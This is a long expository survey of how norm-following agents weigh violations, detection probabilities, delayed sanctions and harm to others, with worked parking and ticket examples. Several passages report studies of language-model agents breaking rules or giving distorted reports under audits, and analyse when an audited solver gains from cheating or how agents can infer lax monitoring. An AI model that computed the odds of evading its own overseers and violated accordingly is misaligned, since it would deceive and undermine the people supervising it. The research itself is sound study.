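| 3 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

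The agent selects the option with the highest utility:

utility = base + (w_f · f) − (w_v · v)

Here "base" is the value of the goal the plan achieves, f is the number of norms it fulfils, v is the number it violates, and w_f and w_v are weights. The scores in the table use a base of 0 and weights of 1, so the agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends help from area 4.

If area 2 were the only destination, the agent would still carry out the evacuation. It would bring the emergency services from area 3 or 4, so it would violate one norm instead of two. An agent that had deleted the plan would leave everyone in the flood. A designer who wants more obedience can set a maximum number of violations, or choose the weights so that the agent discards any plan that it expects to violate a norm.

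Meneguzzi and colleagues use the same weight for every violation, so sending people into an unsafe area scores the same as sending help from too far away. Separate penalties for each norm, as in AOPL-P, would let the agent treat the first violation as worse.

### Why forbidden states are harder than forbidden actions

Area 2 is still safe when the agent considers the plan. The first step makes it unsafe and brings into force the prohibition, which the second step violates. If the agent checked the plan only against the norms in force at the start, it would find nothing wrong. ν-BDI instead simulates the plan on a copy of the agent's beliefs, updating both the beliefs and the active norms after each action.

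Simulation matters even more when a norm forbids a state rather than an action. To check a plan against a ban on phone calls, an agent can look for a step called "make a phone call". But a plan that violates a ban on blocking the emergency exit is unlikely to contain a step called "block the exit", so the agent has to know that putting its suitcase down by the door would block it.

Most BDI systems do not store the effects of each action. They execute an action and then observe the result, which is too late to avoid a violation. Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore require the programmer to describe which beliefs each action adds and removes. A designer could instead rewrite the norm in terms of actions, but would then have to list every action that might block the exit and when it would.

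Even with a description of every action, the simulation has gaps:

- It assumes that every action succeeds, because BDI systems do not usually model failures and their probabilities.
- A plan may contain sub-goals, for which the agent will choose further plans only when it reaches them. The formal definition follows these sub-goals, but the published algorithm simulates only the plan's own action steps, so it could miss a violation inside a sub-plan.
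- It stops when the plan ends. The agent can see that a plan violates a prohibition, but it can count an obligation as violated only if the obligation expires before then.

A more general solution is a planner that searches possible future states. Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, translated norms into temporal logic, which describes how things develop over time, and used them to guide a planner as it generated plans. She connected the planner to 2APL, an existing BDI language, and demonstrated it with traffic laws. Meneguzzi and colleagues object that classical planning can require a great deal of computation, whereas ν-BDI looks ahead only to the end of plans that the programmer has already written. It should therefore need less computation, but they give no run times and leave a detailed analysis of the added computation to future work.

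Winikoff and colleagues attach the consequences to plans in advance. This avoids simulation and is enough for the ticket norm, but in the flood example the programmer would have to foresee that isolating one area makes the next one unsafe.

### Violations that depend on time and chance

An action can also have several possible results, and a norm may concern a whole sequence of events. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) handles both by combining an MDP with linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "at the next step" (X) and "until" (U). The norm that a robot must never be damaged is written G ¬robotDamaged.

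A program converts each formula into an automaton, which serves as a monitor. The automaton reads what is true at each step and remembers only as much of the past as the norm requires. For the ticket norm, it might remember that the passenger has boarded but has not yet bought a ticket. The agent then plans with pairs (s, q), where s is the state of the world and q is the state of the automaton:

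P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads s′, and 0 otherwise

An ordinary MDP policy depends only on the current state. Adding q to the state includes the relevant history, so the agent can calculate how likely an action is to lead to a violation later.

Earlier methods of this kind looked for the policy most likely to satisfy every formula. If two norms conflict, every policy may have zero probability of satisfying every formula, so the method cannot distinguish a minor violation from a disastrous one. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the agent choose at each step which norms to suspend. For each step that a norm is suspended, its automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The agent then looks for a policy that suspends the least important norms for the shortest time.

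One test of the idea used a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares a house with a person. The robot gives a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not interrupting someone who is talking, 200 to avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 to not letting anyone get injured. Suppose the person is talking and may be about to walk into a room with a dangerous mess, and the robot can warn them only by interrupting. If the penalty for each violation is its weight, counted once, the robot should interrupt whenever this prevents a risk of injury greater than 1 in 8,000.

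These weights represent how much a norm matters and need not correspond to a fine. The robot can therefore take an injury into account even if nobody will punish it. But the robot needs the transition probabilities of the MDP, which are often unavailable.

### Learning from penalties for violations

A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need these probabilities, because it can learn which actions lead to high rewards by trying them, usually in a simulation. In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues proposed a "restraining bolt" for such agents, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It uses automata to check whether temporal-logic formulas are satisfied and gives the agent extra reward when they are.

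In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that rewarding an agent for compliance works badly for conditional norms. An agent satisfies a rule against cutting wood from trees whenever it is not at a tree, so it earns a reward at almost every step. It can then collect more reward by making the task last longer.

One example of this is a merchant who gathers resources and sells them at a market. Bandits attack him on the way, and he can fight them or keep trying to escape, though he never succeeds in escaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, no reward for compliance works, because it would have to exceed about 103 to stop him from cutting wood but stay below about 60 to stop him from remaining with the bandits and collecting rewards for not cutting any.

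Their solution is to describe the violation instead and punish the agent when it occurs, an approach that follows Anderson's definition of obligation. The merchant then gains nothing by waiting. The description depends on the kind of norm:

| Kind of obligation | What counts as a violation | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Do α whenever β is true | β is true and α is not | F(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Achieve α before deadline δ | After β, α stays false until δ | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |
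| Maintain α until deadline δ | After β, α becomes false before δ | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |

Once a violation has occurred, "eventually a violation occurs" remains true. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation, so that the agent is penalized again if it commits another one, but not if it stops.

The merchant trained for 5,000 episodes on each of three sets of norms. In the first set, he lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to give up his goods during an attack there. The second of these norms is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area and surrendered his goods when the bandits attacked. Later, when he had a choice, he avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through it offered more resources. Without the reset, he would have had no reason to avoid it, because his first violation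 would already have determined the penalty.

In the second test, he loses 100 points for cutting wood, but he gets them back if he had no wood, because he is then permitted to cut it. He cut wood exactly once. In the third, he loses 50 points if he does not reach the market before sunset, and he took a shorter, less profitable route to get there in time.

The trained merchant has learned a value for each action that already includes the penalties it tends to lead to, whereas the AOPL-P planner inspects a plan and lists its violations. Neufeld and colleagues had to extend the usual method so that the merchant's norms could refer to actions as well as states, because temporal-logic techniques for MDPs normally attach labels to states. Forbidden actions are therefore harder for these techniques to handle than forbidden states, while the reverse is true in BDI systems.

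Neufeld and colleagues found suitable penalties by trial and error, so the amounts are simply those that made this merchant comply on this map. An agent cannot use them to predict the consequences of a violation where it cannot choose the penalty.

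## Estimating the chance and the cost of a sanction

The merchant in the restraining-bolt experiments was penalized for every violation, and the AOPL-P planner counts every penalty in full. But a train passenger without a ticket usually doesn't meet an inspector. To decide whether to buy a ticket, he has to estimate how likely a sanction is and how much it would cost him.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. If a ticket costs 4, the fine for riding without one is 60 and the probability of detection is 5%, the expected fine is 3. A passenger who cares only about money therefore rides without a ticket.

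Multiplying like this works if the sanction is a sum of money and nothing else changes, but not if the railway bans him from its trains, because what he loses then depends on the journeys he would have made later.

### Building a normative MDP

Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski (2010), in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, dealt with this by giving the agent a second model of the world, which represents life after the sanction. Later papers developed the idea under the name normative Markov decision process, or NMDP. The agent builds the model as follows:

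1. It starts with an ordinary MDP that contains no norms, such as a model of the commuter's possible journeys.
2. It chooses which norms to consider breaking and makes a copy of the MDP for each of them.
3. It changes each copy to show the reaction to that violation. A reaction can remove actions, as a ban removes "board the train" at every station. It can also change transition probabilities. If guards search the commuter every morning from now on, he can still board but is more likely to be late.
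4. It makes the remaining norms unbreakable in the copies. Where a norm forbids an action, the agent deletes that action, and where a norm requires one, it deletes all the others.
5. It connects the original to the copies by splitting the transitions of every violating action. If p is the detection probability, each transition leads to its usual next state in the original with weight 1 − p, and to the same state in the copy with weight p.

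Suppose that the train gets the commuter to work on time with probability 0.9, and that the detection probability is 0.05. Boarding without a ticket then has four possible results:

| Next state | In the original | In the copy with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| At work on time | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| At work late | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 |

The probabilities add up to 1, so the connected model is itself an MDP, and standard algorithms can solve it. Fagundes and colleagues leave the calculation to those algorithms. Putting the split transitions into the usual equation for the value of an action gives

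Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [(1 − p) · V(s′) + p · V_c(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ without a sanction, and V_c(s′) is the value of continuing from the same state in the copy. In both cases, the agent is assumed to take the best action still available to it. If an action violates no norm, p is 0 and the equation reduces to the ordinary one.

The expected cost of the sanction is the part that the violation takes away:

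γ · p · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [V(s′) − V_c(s′)]

The difference in the brackets is the same for a flat fine whatever the agent had planned, but for a ban it depends on the agent's plans. Suppose the train is worth 5 more per day to the commuter than his next-best way of getting to work, after paying for the ticket, and γ is 0.99 per day. He loses 5 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 495 from a permanent ban starting tomorrow, so at a detection probability of 0.05 his expected loss is about 25, and he should buy the ticket for 4. Someone who takes the train on average one day in ten loses only about 50 from the same ban. The expected loss is then 2.5, so riding without a ticket saves money on average.

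The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When γ is 0.9, the ban costs the daily commuter only 45, and its expected cost of 2.25 no longer justifies buying a ticket. A designer who chooses γ to make an agent learn faster may therefore make it indifferent to losing access.

The 2010 model has no separate field for a penalty, so a designer would have to represent a fine indirectly, for example by including the agent's money in the state. *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, 2014) defines a sanction as a penalty plus a forced change of state. In its simulation, agents travel along one-way lanes, and the enforcer penalizes an agent going the wrong way and turns it round. The probability of detection can depend on the state as well as the norm, so a model of the railway could make inspection more likely at the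 main station.

The number of copies of the world also grows quickly as norms are added. An agent that can lose its train access under one norm and its parking permit under another needs a further copy in which it has lost both. With ten norms, covering every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the world. The 2010 agent reduces this number by considering violations of only some norms.

An agent can use the same method before it accepts any norms. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) applied NMDPs to electronic contracts in a simulated market for aircraft maintenance and parts. Before signing a contract, the agent computes a policy, which specifies an action for every state, and calculates its expected utility under the contract and its risk of violating the norms.

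All these calculations need a value for p, which is often the probability that several events all happen. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report one another for violating norms, and their instructions warn that a report may lead to a ban. If a witness notices half of all violations and reports 40% of those, and a quarter of the reports lead to a ban, p is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. An agent that used only the chance of being noticed, 0.5, would overestimate its risk of a ban tenfold.

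### The break-even point in the Parking World

Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities*, describe an agent driving a car in an unfamiliar city, where it has to drop off a passenger. It knows the streets but not what the signs mean or how often traffic wardens patrol. The researchers turned this problem into a small test called the Parking World, in which an agent drives from one corner of a 5 × 5 grid to the opposite corner.

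The agent gets 100 points for arriving and loses 4 for each ordinary cell it visits. It can park once on the way. The legal parking cell is worth 20 points. The illegal one is worth 50 if the enforcer doesn't detect the violation and −100 if it does. After the agent has parked, both cells become ordinary.

Each parking cell is four moves from the start and four from the destination, so travel costs and discounting affect both options equally. If p is the detection probability, illegal parking is worth the same as legal parking when

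50(1 − p) − 100p = 20

50 − 150p = 20

p = 0.2

An agent that maximises its expected reward parks illegally if the chance of being caught is below 0.2 and legally if it is above 0.2. This break-even point is the extra reward from an undetected violation compared with complying, divided by the difference in reward between escaping and getting caught. Here it is 30/150. Making the sanction −200 would lower it to 30/250, or 0.12.

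When an enforcer describes the risk only in words, an agent can use the same calculation to find how likely a fine must be before a violation stops saving money on average. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told language models working as purchasing assistants to use environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. With a fine of $4,800 and an audit described as "possible", a violation saves money if the chance of a fine is below one half. With a fine of $7,200 and a "likely" audit, the chance must be below one third. With a fine of $2,400 and an "unlikely" audit, a violation saves money unless the fine is certain.

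Some of the models complied less when the prompt mentioned a fine, even though adding a fine can never make a violation more profitable. Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule every time when it was given as a command with no fine, but only 34% of the time when the prompt added the small, unlikely fine. These models were evidently not just calculating the expected cost of a violation.

A model may also fail to do the calculation. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models choose between truthful and distorted reports under different audit rules. When a table gave the expected utility of each option, the models almost always followed it. Given only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even under the rule that made it the best option. It would therefore be safer to compute the expected cost in a separate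 program and give the model the result.

### Learning the detection probability

Li and colleagues gave their agents neither the detection probability nor the transition probabilities. The agents had to learn from rewards, using one of two standard algorithms. Both keep an estimated value V(s) for each cell and adjust it after every move. SARSA uses the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

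where r is the reward, s′ is the cell the agent actually moved to, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Q-learning replaces s′ with the best cell the agent could have moved to. In both cases, the agent made a random move 10% of the time in order to keep exploring, and γ was 0.9.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the detection probability fixed during each run. They tested values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then in steps of 0.01 around the point where the agent's preference changed. For each setting, the agent completed ten runs of a million episodes, where an episode is one trip across the grid.

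The SARSA agent switched from illegal to legal parking at a detection probability of about 0.22, close to the calculated 0.2. Li and colleagues do not discuss the difference. Random moves may explain it, because the calculation assumes that the agent reaches the cell it is heading for and then drives straight to its destination. Noise may also have contributed. At 0.22, illegal parking is worth 17 points on average and legal parking 20, but each illegal stop brings either 50 or −100, so an agent would need almost 4,000 illegal stops to estimate the average for illegal parking with a standard error of one point. Both explanations are inferences, and neither accounts for why the agent erred towards illegal parking.

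The number of violations is itself a serious practical problem. A simulated car can park illegally thousands of times to learn whether doing so is worthwhile, but people would not accept this from a real car.

Li and colleagues also report that reducing the detection probability below 0.18 had very little effect on the learned value of the illegal cell, even though the expected reward for parking there rises from 23 at 0.18 to 50 at 0. The point at which the agent switched is therefore better evidence than the learned values that it learned about enforcement.

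Q-learning did worse at detection probabilities below 0.15, where the choice should have been easiest. The agent gave the two parking cells almost the same value. Li and colleagues could not explain this and left it for future work. Uncertainty about enforcement is unlikely to be the cause, because the problem remained when the detection probability was 0 and illegal parking always scored 30 points more. The way the algorithm handled this particular grid seems a more likely cause.

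Another experiment changed the detection probability partway through. The agents trained with no enforcement until their values for the two parking cells settled, and then made 1,000 trips with learning switched off. Next, the enforcer began to detect every violation, and the agents trained for 1,000 more episodes before making another 1,000 trips without learning.

The SARSA agent earned about 110 points per trip while enforcement was off. When the probability of detection jumped to 1, its reward dropped at once, but after a few bad episodes it switched to legal parking and earned about 80, a difference of 30, as expected from the parking rewards. Before the change, the Q-learning agent alternated between the two cells because it valued them almost equally. Afterwards, it quickly learned to do about as well as the SARSA agent.

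A jump in enforcement from 0 to 1 is the easiest change for an agent to notice, because the agent had been parking illegally on every trip and was then suddenly sanctioned every time. If enforcement had instead fallen from 1 to 0, an agent that had learned to park legally would have found out only when a random move took it to the illegal cell.

### When the enforcer hides or changes the probability

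This difference gives enforcers a reason to keep agents uncertain about the chance of being detected. In *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014) trained eleven agents in an earlier Parking World, each at a different detection probability from 0 to 1, and then put them all in a world where it was 0.5. Agents that had learned a lower probability received more sanctions than they expected, so they could tell that their estimate was wrong. Agents that had learned a higher probability got the reward they expected, so they had no reason to change.

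An enforcer can exploit this by watching new agents closely and relaxing once they have formed their estimates. The agents continue to behave as if the risk were high, while the enforcer uses fewer resources. The rewards in Meneguzzi and colleagues' experiment do not support their further claim that the cautious agents could have earned more by exploiting the lower enforcement. Stopping in the forbidden cell brought 0.5 if undetected and −1 if detected, an average of −0.25 at a detection probability of 0.5, while an ordinary cell brought −0.04. Stopping in the forbidden cell would have been the better choice only if the true probability had been below about a third.

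The US Internal Revenue Service has also withheld details of how it chooses which tax returns to audit, partly because people who know that nobody will audit them may stop complying. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a paper on audit selection, gives the same reason for making audits partly random. It also warns that economic models of deterrence make strong assumptions about what taxpayers know of the audit rate, and that evidence on this is limited. A simulated agent that has the exact value of p may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond.

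An agent can sometimes estimate the risk of a sanction without violating the norm. A commuter with a valid ticket sees how often inspectors come through the train and can learn from watching others pay fines. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, Lukyanov (2025) analyses what a firm can infer when no audit happens. The firm does not know whether its inspector works normally or lacks the capacity to carry out many audits, and each period without an audit makes a lack of capacity more likely.

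Suppose a normal inspector audits in half of all periods, a constrained one audits in a tenth, and the firm initially considers both equally likely. It expects an audit with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the following estimates as time passes:

| What the firm has seen | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.30 |
| One period without an audit | 64% | 0.24 |
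| Three periods without an audit | 85% | 0.16 |
| Five periods without an audit | 95% | 0.12 |
| Five periods without an audit, then an audit that finds nothing | 79% | 0.18 |

The firm's estimate changes in the table while the inspector's capacity stays the same. If the estimate falls far enough, violating becomes profitable. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap, because the firm violates even if the inspector is normal and trying as hard as possible. In his model, a detected violation ends the relationship, so the firm has to weigh its future earnings against the gain from violating, much as the commuter has to value his future train journeys.

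Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough run without audits leads a firm to commit a violation, but the run his proof requires can be very long if the firm is patient. He also assumes that the firm sees every audit, including those that find nothing. An agent that sees only sanctions could not tell whether the inspector never came or came and missed the violation.

The detection probability can also depend on what the agents themselves do. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, one program, the solver, answers questions and another, the auditor, decides whether to check the answers. The solver gains Ω from giving a persuasive wrong answer, and an audit that catches it lowers its reward from r_A to r_M. It does better by answering properly if

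p · (r_A − r_M) > Ω

Setting the two sides equal gives p = Ω / (r_A − r_M), which is the Parking World calculation in other symbols. But here the auditor chooses p, and auditing takes resources. If nearly every answer is sound, the auditor has little reason to check, but if it stops checking, the solver has more reason to cheat.

If neither the solver nor the auditor has an incentive to change its behaviour, the auditor must be checking with exactly the break-even probability. This probability is 0.2 with the parking rewards and falls to 0.12 if the sanction becomes −200. How often the solver answers properly in this equilibrium depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs, so a harsher sanction reduces audits without reducing violations.

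Agarwal and colleagues add that this balance is not stable in general, so both rates may keep shifting. An agent in such a system can be wrong about p even if it has counted every past audit correctly. Its estimate should account for why the enforcer audits, especially if many similar agents are about to exploit the same gap.

### Sanctions that come late

An agent may also conclude that it has escaped a sanction when the sanction is only late. Suppose that 20% of parking violations lead to a fine and that the letters arrive evenly over the following four weeks. After two weeks without a letter, the chance that one is still on its way is 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1), or 11%. An agent that treats the violation as unpunished from the first day will underestimate the risk. When the letter arrives, the agent may attribute the fine to whatever it was doing that morning. To prevent this, the designer can include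 the unresolved violation in the agent's state, which in effect adds another copy of the world where the agent has neither escaped nor been sanctioned yet.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the delay from the earliest action that violates a policy to the earliest time at which the audit record shows the violation. This delay is undefined for violations that nobody detects, so its average does not measure the probability of detection, and an agent needs both figures.

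Waiting for more evidence can make detection more reliable but weaken the deterrent. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) considers an overseer who reviews an AI agent's work in blocks of n signals, such as logs or test results, and restricts the agent's access if any signal in the block looks suspicious. For one kind of misconduct, the chance of a restriction is 1 − (3/5)ⁿ. A larger block makes a restriction more likely, but the agent discounts the restriction more because it comes n periods later.

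If the agent loses L when it is restricted, the threat outweighs a gain of up to γⁿ · [1 − (3/5)ⁿ] · L. The table uses a γ of 0.9 for illustration and leaves out the possibility that the overseer restricts an honest agent by mistake.

| Signals in a block | Chance of a restriction | Largest gain the threat outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.36 L |
| 3 | 78% | 0.57 L |
| 5 | 92% | 0.54 L |
| 10 | 99% | 0.35 L |

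Checking signals in blocks of ten catches almost all misconduct of this kind, but deters it slightly less than checking a single signal immediately. An agent that estimates whether a sanction will come, but not when, cannot distinguish these cases.

### Violations forced by chance

An agent can also violate a norm without choosing to. Traffic may force the car in the foreign city to stop in a no-parking zone, and a warden who sees only that it has stopped there will still fine it. So even a plan with no deliberate violation has an expected sanction.

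Suppose that a route passes through a no-parking cell, that traffic forces a stop there on 5% of trips, and that the enforcer detects 40% of violations and deducts 100 points for each one it detects. The expected sanction per trip is 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2 points. If avoiding the cell takes two extra moves, each of which loses 4 points, an agent that obeys the norm only to avoid sanctions will take the direct route. An agent that avoided every chance of a violation would take the detour, losing 8 points to save an expected 2.

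The agent also needs a plan for what to do after it violates a norm by chance. The vacuum-cleaning robot of Kasenberg and Scheutz has a policy for the states it may reach by chance, so it still tries to follow its other norms after an unlucky violation.

Some enforcers excuse violations that the agent could not have prevented. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn norms, offers a way to identify such violations. Its test was written for a related problem, in which an agent escapes a norm by bringing about an exception to it, like a passenger who breaks the ticket machine so that he no longer needs a ticket. The thesis treats the agent as responsible if it took an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have.

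Under the same test applied to violations, the driver would be responsible for the forced stop if he could have taken the detour, but not if there was no other road. If an enforcer makes this distinction, the agent needs separate estimates of p for violations it chooses, risks it could have avoided, and unavoidable accidents.

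## Predicting the effects on other agents

Suppose a neighbour lives next to the illegal space in the Parking World and loses 30 points when a car left there blocks her driveway. If the detection probability is 0.1, parking illegally is worth 50 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = 35 points to the driver, and parking legally is worth 20. A driver who considers only his own reward therefore blocks the driveway.

The neighbour loses 30 points whether or not a warden comes past. The sanction is at best a rough measure of her loss, because an authority usually sets the amount in advance for every driveway.

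If the driver gives the neighbour's loss a weight of w, he complies when

35 − 30w < 20

w > 0.5

If the designer had added her loss to the fine instead, the driver would count only a tenth of it, and w would have to exceed 5.

The agent still has to work out the figure of 30. It can do this by estimating what the neighbour will still be able to do, what would have happened to her otherwise, or how far each option serves what she values.

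### What others can still do afterwards

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, train an agent that uses a place before other people do, like a student in a shared kitchen. While the agent works, it receives its ordinary reward r₁ multiplied by α₁. When it finishes, its last reward also depends on the state s′ that it leaves behind:

reward = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

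The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients, and an agent with α₂ = 0 is indifferent to everyone else. F(s′) measures how good the final state is for others. It uses value functions V, each of which gives the total reward somebody can expect from a given state onwards. The agent doesn't have to know who will come next, but it needs a list of possible value functions and the probability P(V) of each.

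| F(s′) | What the agent cares about |
|---|---|
| Σ P(V) · V(s′) | the average value for others |
| min V(s′) | the value in the worst case that is possible |
| Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | not leaving others worse off than in the starting state s₀ |

If the reward uses the average or the worst case, the agent also earns reward by helping others. Comparing with the starting state removes this incentive, so it fits a prohibition better. For example, a rule against blocking a driveway doesn't require drivers to sweep it.

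The neighbour's 30-point loss could be an average. Perhaps she needs her car three days in ten and loses 100 points if she can't get it out. An agent that considers the worst case would use the 100-point loss, and would comply at any weight above 0.15.

In the kitchen experiments, the agent was certain of the next user's value function. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared this agent with one that ignored others and one that assumed the next user would have the same abilities as itself. Each entry below gives the agent's extra steps, then the next user's.

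| Task | Ignores others | Assumes the next user is like itself | Knows the next user's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Clean up peanuts before a user with an allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Put the salt back for a shorter user | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheat the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

Avoiding harm took the agent one or two extra steps, but it had to know whom it might harm. The agent that judged the effects on others by its own abilities wiped the kitchen without disinfecting it, so the user with the allergy still couldn't cook. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proposes that an agent estimate other agents' rewards by projecting its own onto them. An agent that does this needs no information about their reward functions, but it is prone to the same mistake.

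A neighbour may also need her driveway while the driver is still parked there. In an earlier version of the work, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) let two agents act at the same time and gave the caring agent a share of the other's reward at every step. Both had to build a box in a factory with only one key.

| Weight on the second agent | Caring agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
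|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| from 1/90 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The caring agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so it will return the key if it gives the other agent's points a weight just above 1/90. If the weight is above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, which moves 8 points to the other agent without raising the total. When the agents took turns instead, a first agent with a high enough weight carried materials for the second, and lost more than the second gained.

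An agent can also affect another agent through a third. In another test, agent 2 loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. Agent 1 walks around the garden when it gives that loss a weight of 1, but with a weight of 10 it spends 50 points on a fence, which also keeps agent 3 out and forces agent 3 to take a longer path.

The method assumes that other agents follow fixed policies, so it doesn't account for the neighbour starting to leave her car on the street to avoid being blocked in. If the list of value functions is wrong, the agent can do harm while trying to help. It may also avoid finishing if it expects a bad final reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step has a negative reward, γ is 1 and the agent can finish from any state.

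Predicting effects on other agents does not require reinforcement learning. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines harmful side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act, and translates the task of avoiding them into a form that a cost-minimising planner can solve. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends an existing learning method to some effects on what others know and believe. A car in a no-parking zone may have such an effect if it leads a visitor to think that parking there is legal.

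### What would have happened otherwise

A person can be badly off after a violation without being badly off because of it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, separate the two by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action ā. If the agent did a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

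Here y* ranges over the outcomes that the default action could have had, given everything known about the case, and U is the person's utility. The maximum keeps only the cases where the person would have been better off under the default action. To predict harm before acting, the agent averages h over the possible outcomes y.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. The other cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rates are equal. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0. The second treatment makes up for this by saving more patients who would have died untreated (40% of all patients, compared with 30% for the first).

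An agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore have the agent maximise U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ sets the penalty for harm. With λ above 0, the agent accepts extra harm only for a benefit at least 1 + λ times as large. Their agent serves the person it might harm, as a doctor does. The driver's interests conflict with the neighbour's, so a designer could subtract w · h from the driver's own reward, where h is the harm to the neighbour and w is the weight given to it.

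This method requires more knowledge than the kitchen agent needed. The agent can't tell from outcome statistics which of the people who died would otherwise have lived, so it needs a causal model of how actions and background conditions produce outcomes. Without one, it can still sometimes calculate an upper bound on the harm.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the best dose, they could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. The result comes from a statistical model, not from treating patients, but it suggests that an agent may be able to avoid much of the harm it does while giving up little of the benefit.

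They also prove that, for any objective an agent can calculate from circumstances, action and outcome alone, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make that objective recommend needless harm. This holds under mild conditions, even if the agent retrains after the change. The result matters for anyone who writes harm into a norm as a fixed penalty, as Tummala and Inclezan did with 50 points for endangering pedestrians. However, the proof shows only that such a change exists, and it may be unlikely.

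Fixed penalties can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose the disease becomes fatal for everyone left untreated. The second treatment now harms nobody by this definition, because the patients it kills would have died anyway. It also saves 80% of patients, while the first saves 60%. A fixed penalty for each death after the second treatment would still count against it.

### Choosing the default

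The amount of harm depends on the default, which Richens and colleagues let the user of the formula choose. They compare a doctor and a passer-by who both do nothing for a patient, though only the doctor has a duty to treat. The doctor's natural default is to give the treatment, so doing nothing is harmful, while the passer-by, whose natural default is to do nothing, has only failed to help.

This suggests compliance as the obvious default for a norm-aware agent. The neighbour's loss is then the difference between her day with the driveway blocked and her day with the car parked legally. But an agent that compares every action with compliance will always find that complying does no harm, however bad the norm is. In another of their examples, a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. The treatment counts as harmless if the default is to follow the guidelines.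 A designer can guard against this by calculating the harm a second time, with doing nothing as the default.

The formula also has a problem when someone else would have done the same damage. If another driver was about to take the illegal space, the neighbour would have been blocked in anyway, so the formula gives a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues discuss a thief who robs a man just before a second thief would have done so. They solve the problem by holding fixed what the second thief actually did, which was to take nothing. Without the first theft, the victim would then have kept his property, so the first thief harmed him. The same method gives the full 30 points of harm in the parking case.

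That correction is wrong in other cases. Someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture acts because of what the torturer would do. Richens and colleagues show that the same causal model can describe both this case and that of a thief who takes one dollar before a rival can take two. They conclude that direct harm and total harm are different quantities, and that the user has to decide which matters. For an agent considering a violation for its own gain, direct harm seems the safer choice, because otherwise the agent could excuse almost anything by pointing to a worse offender. Total harm matters if the agent breaks the norm to prevent something worse.

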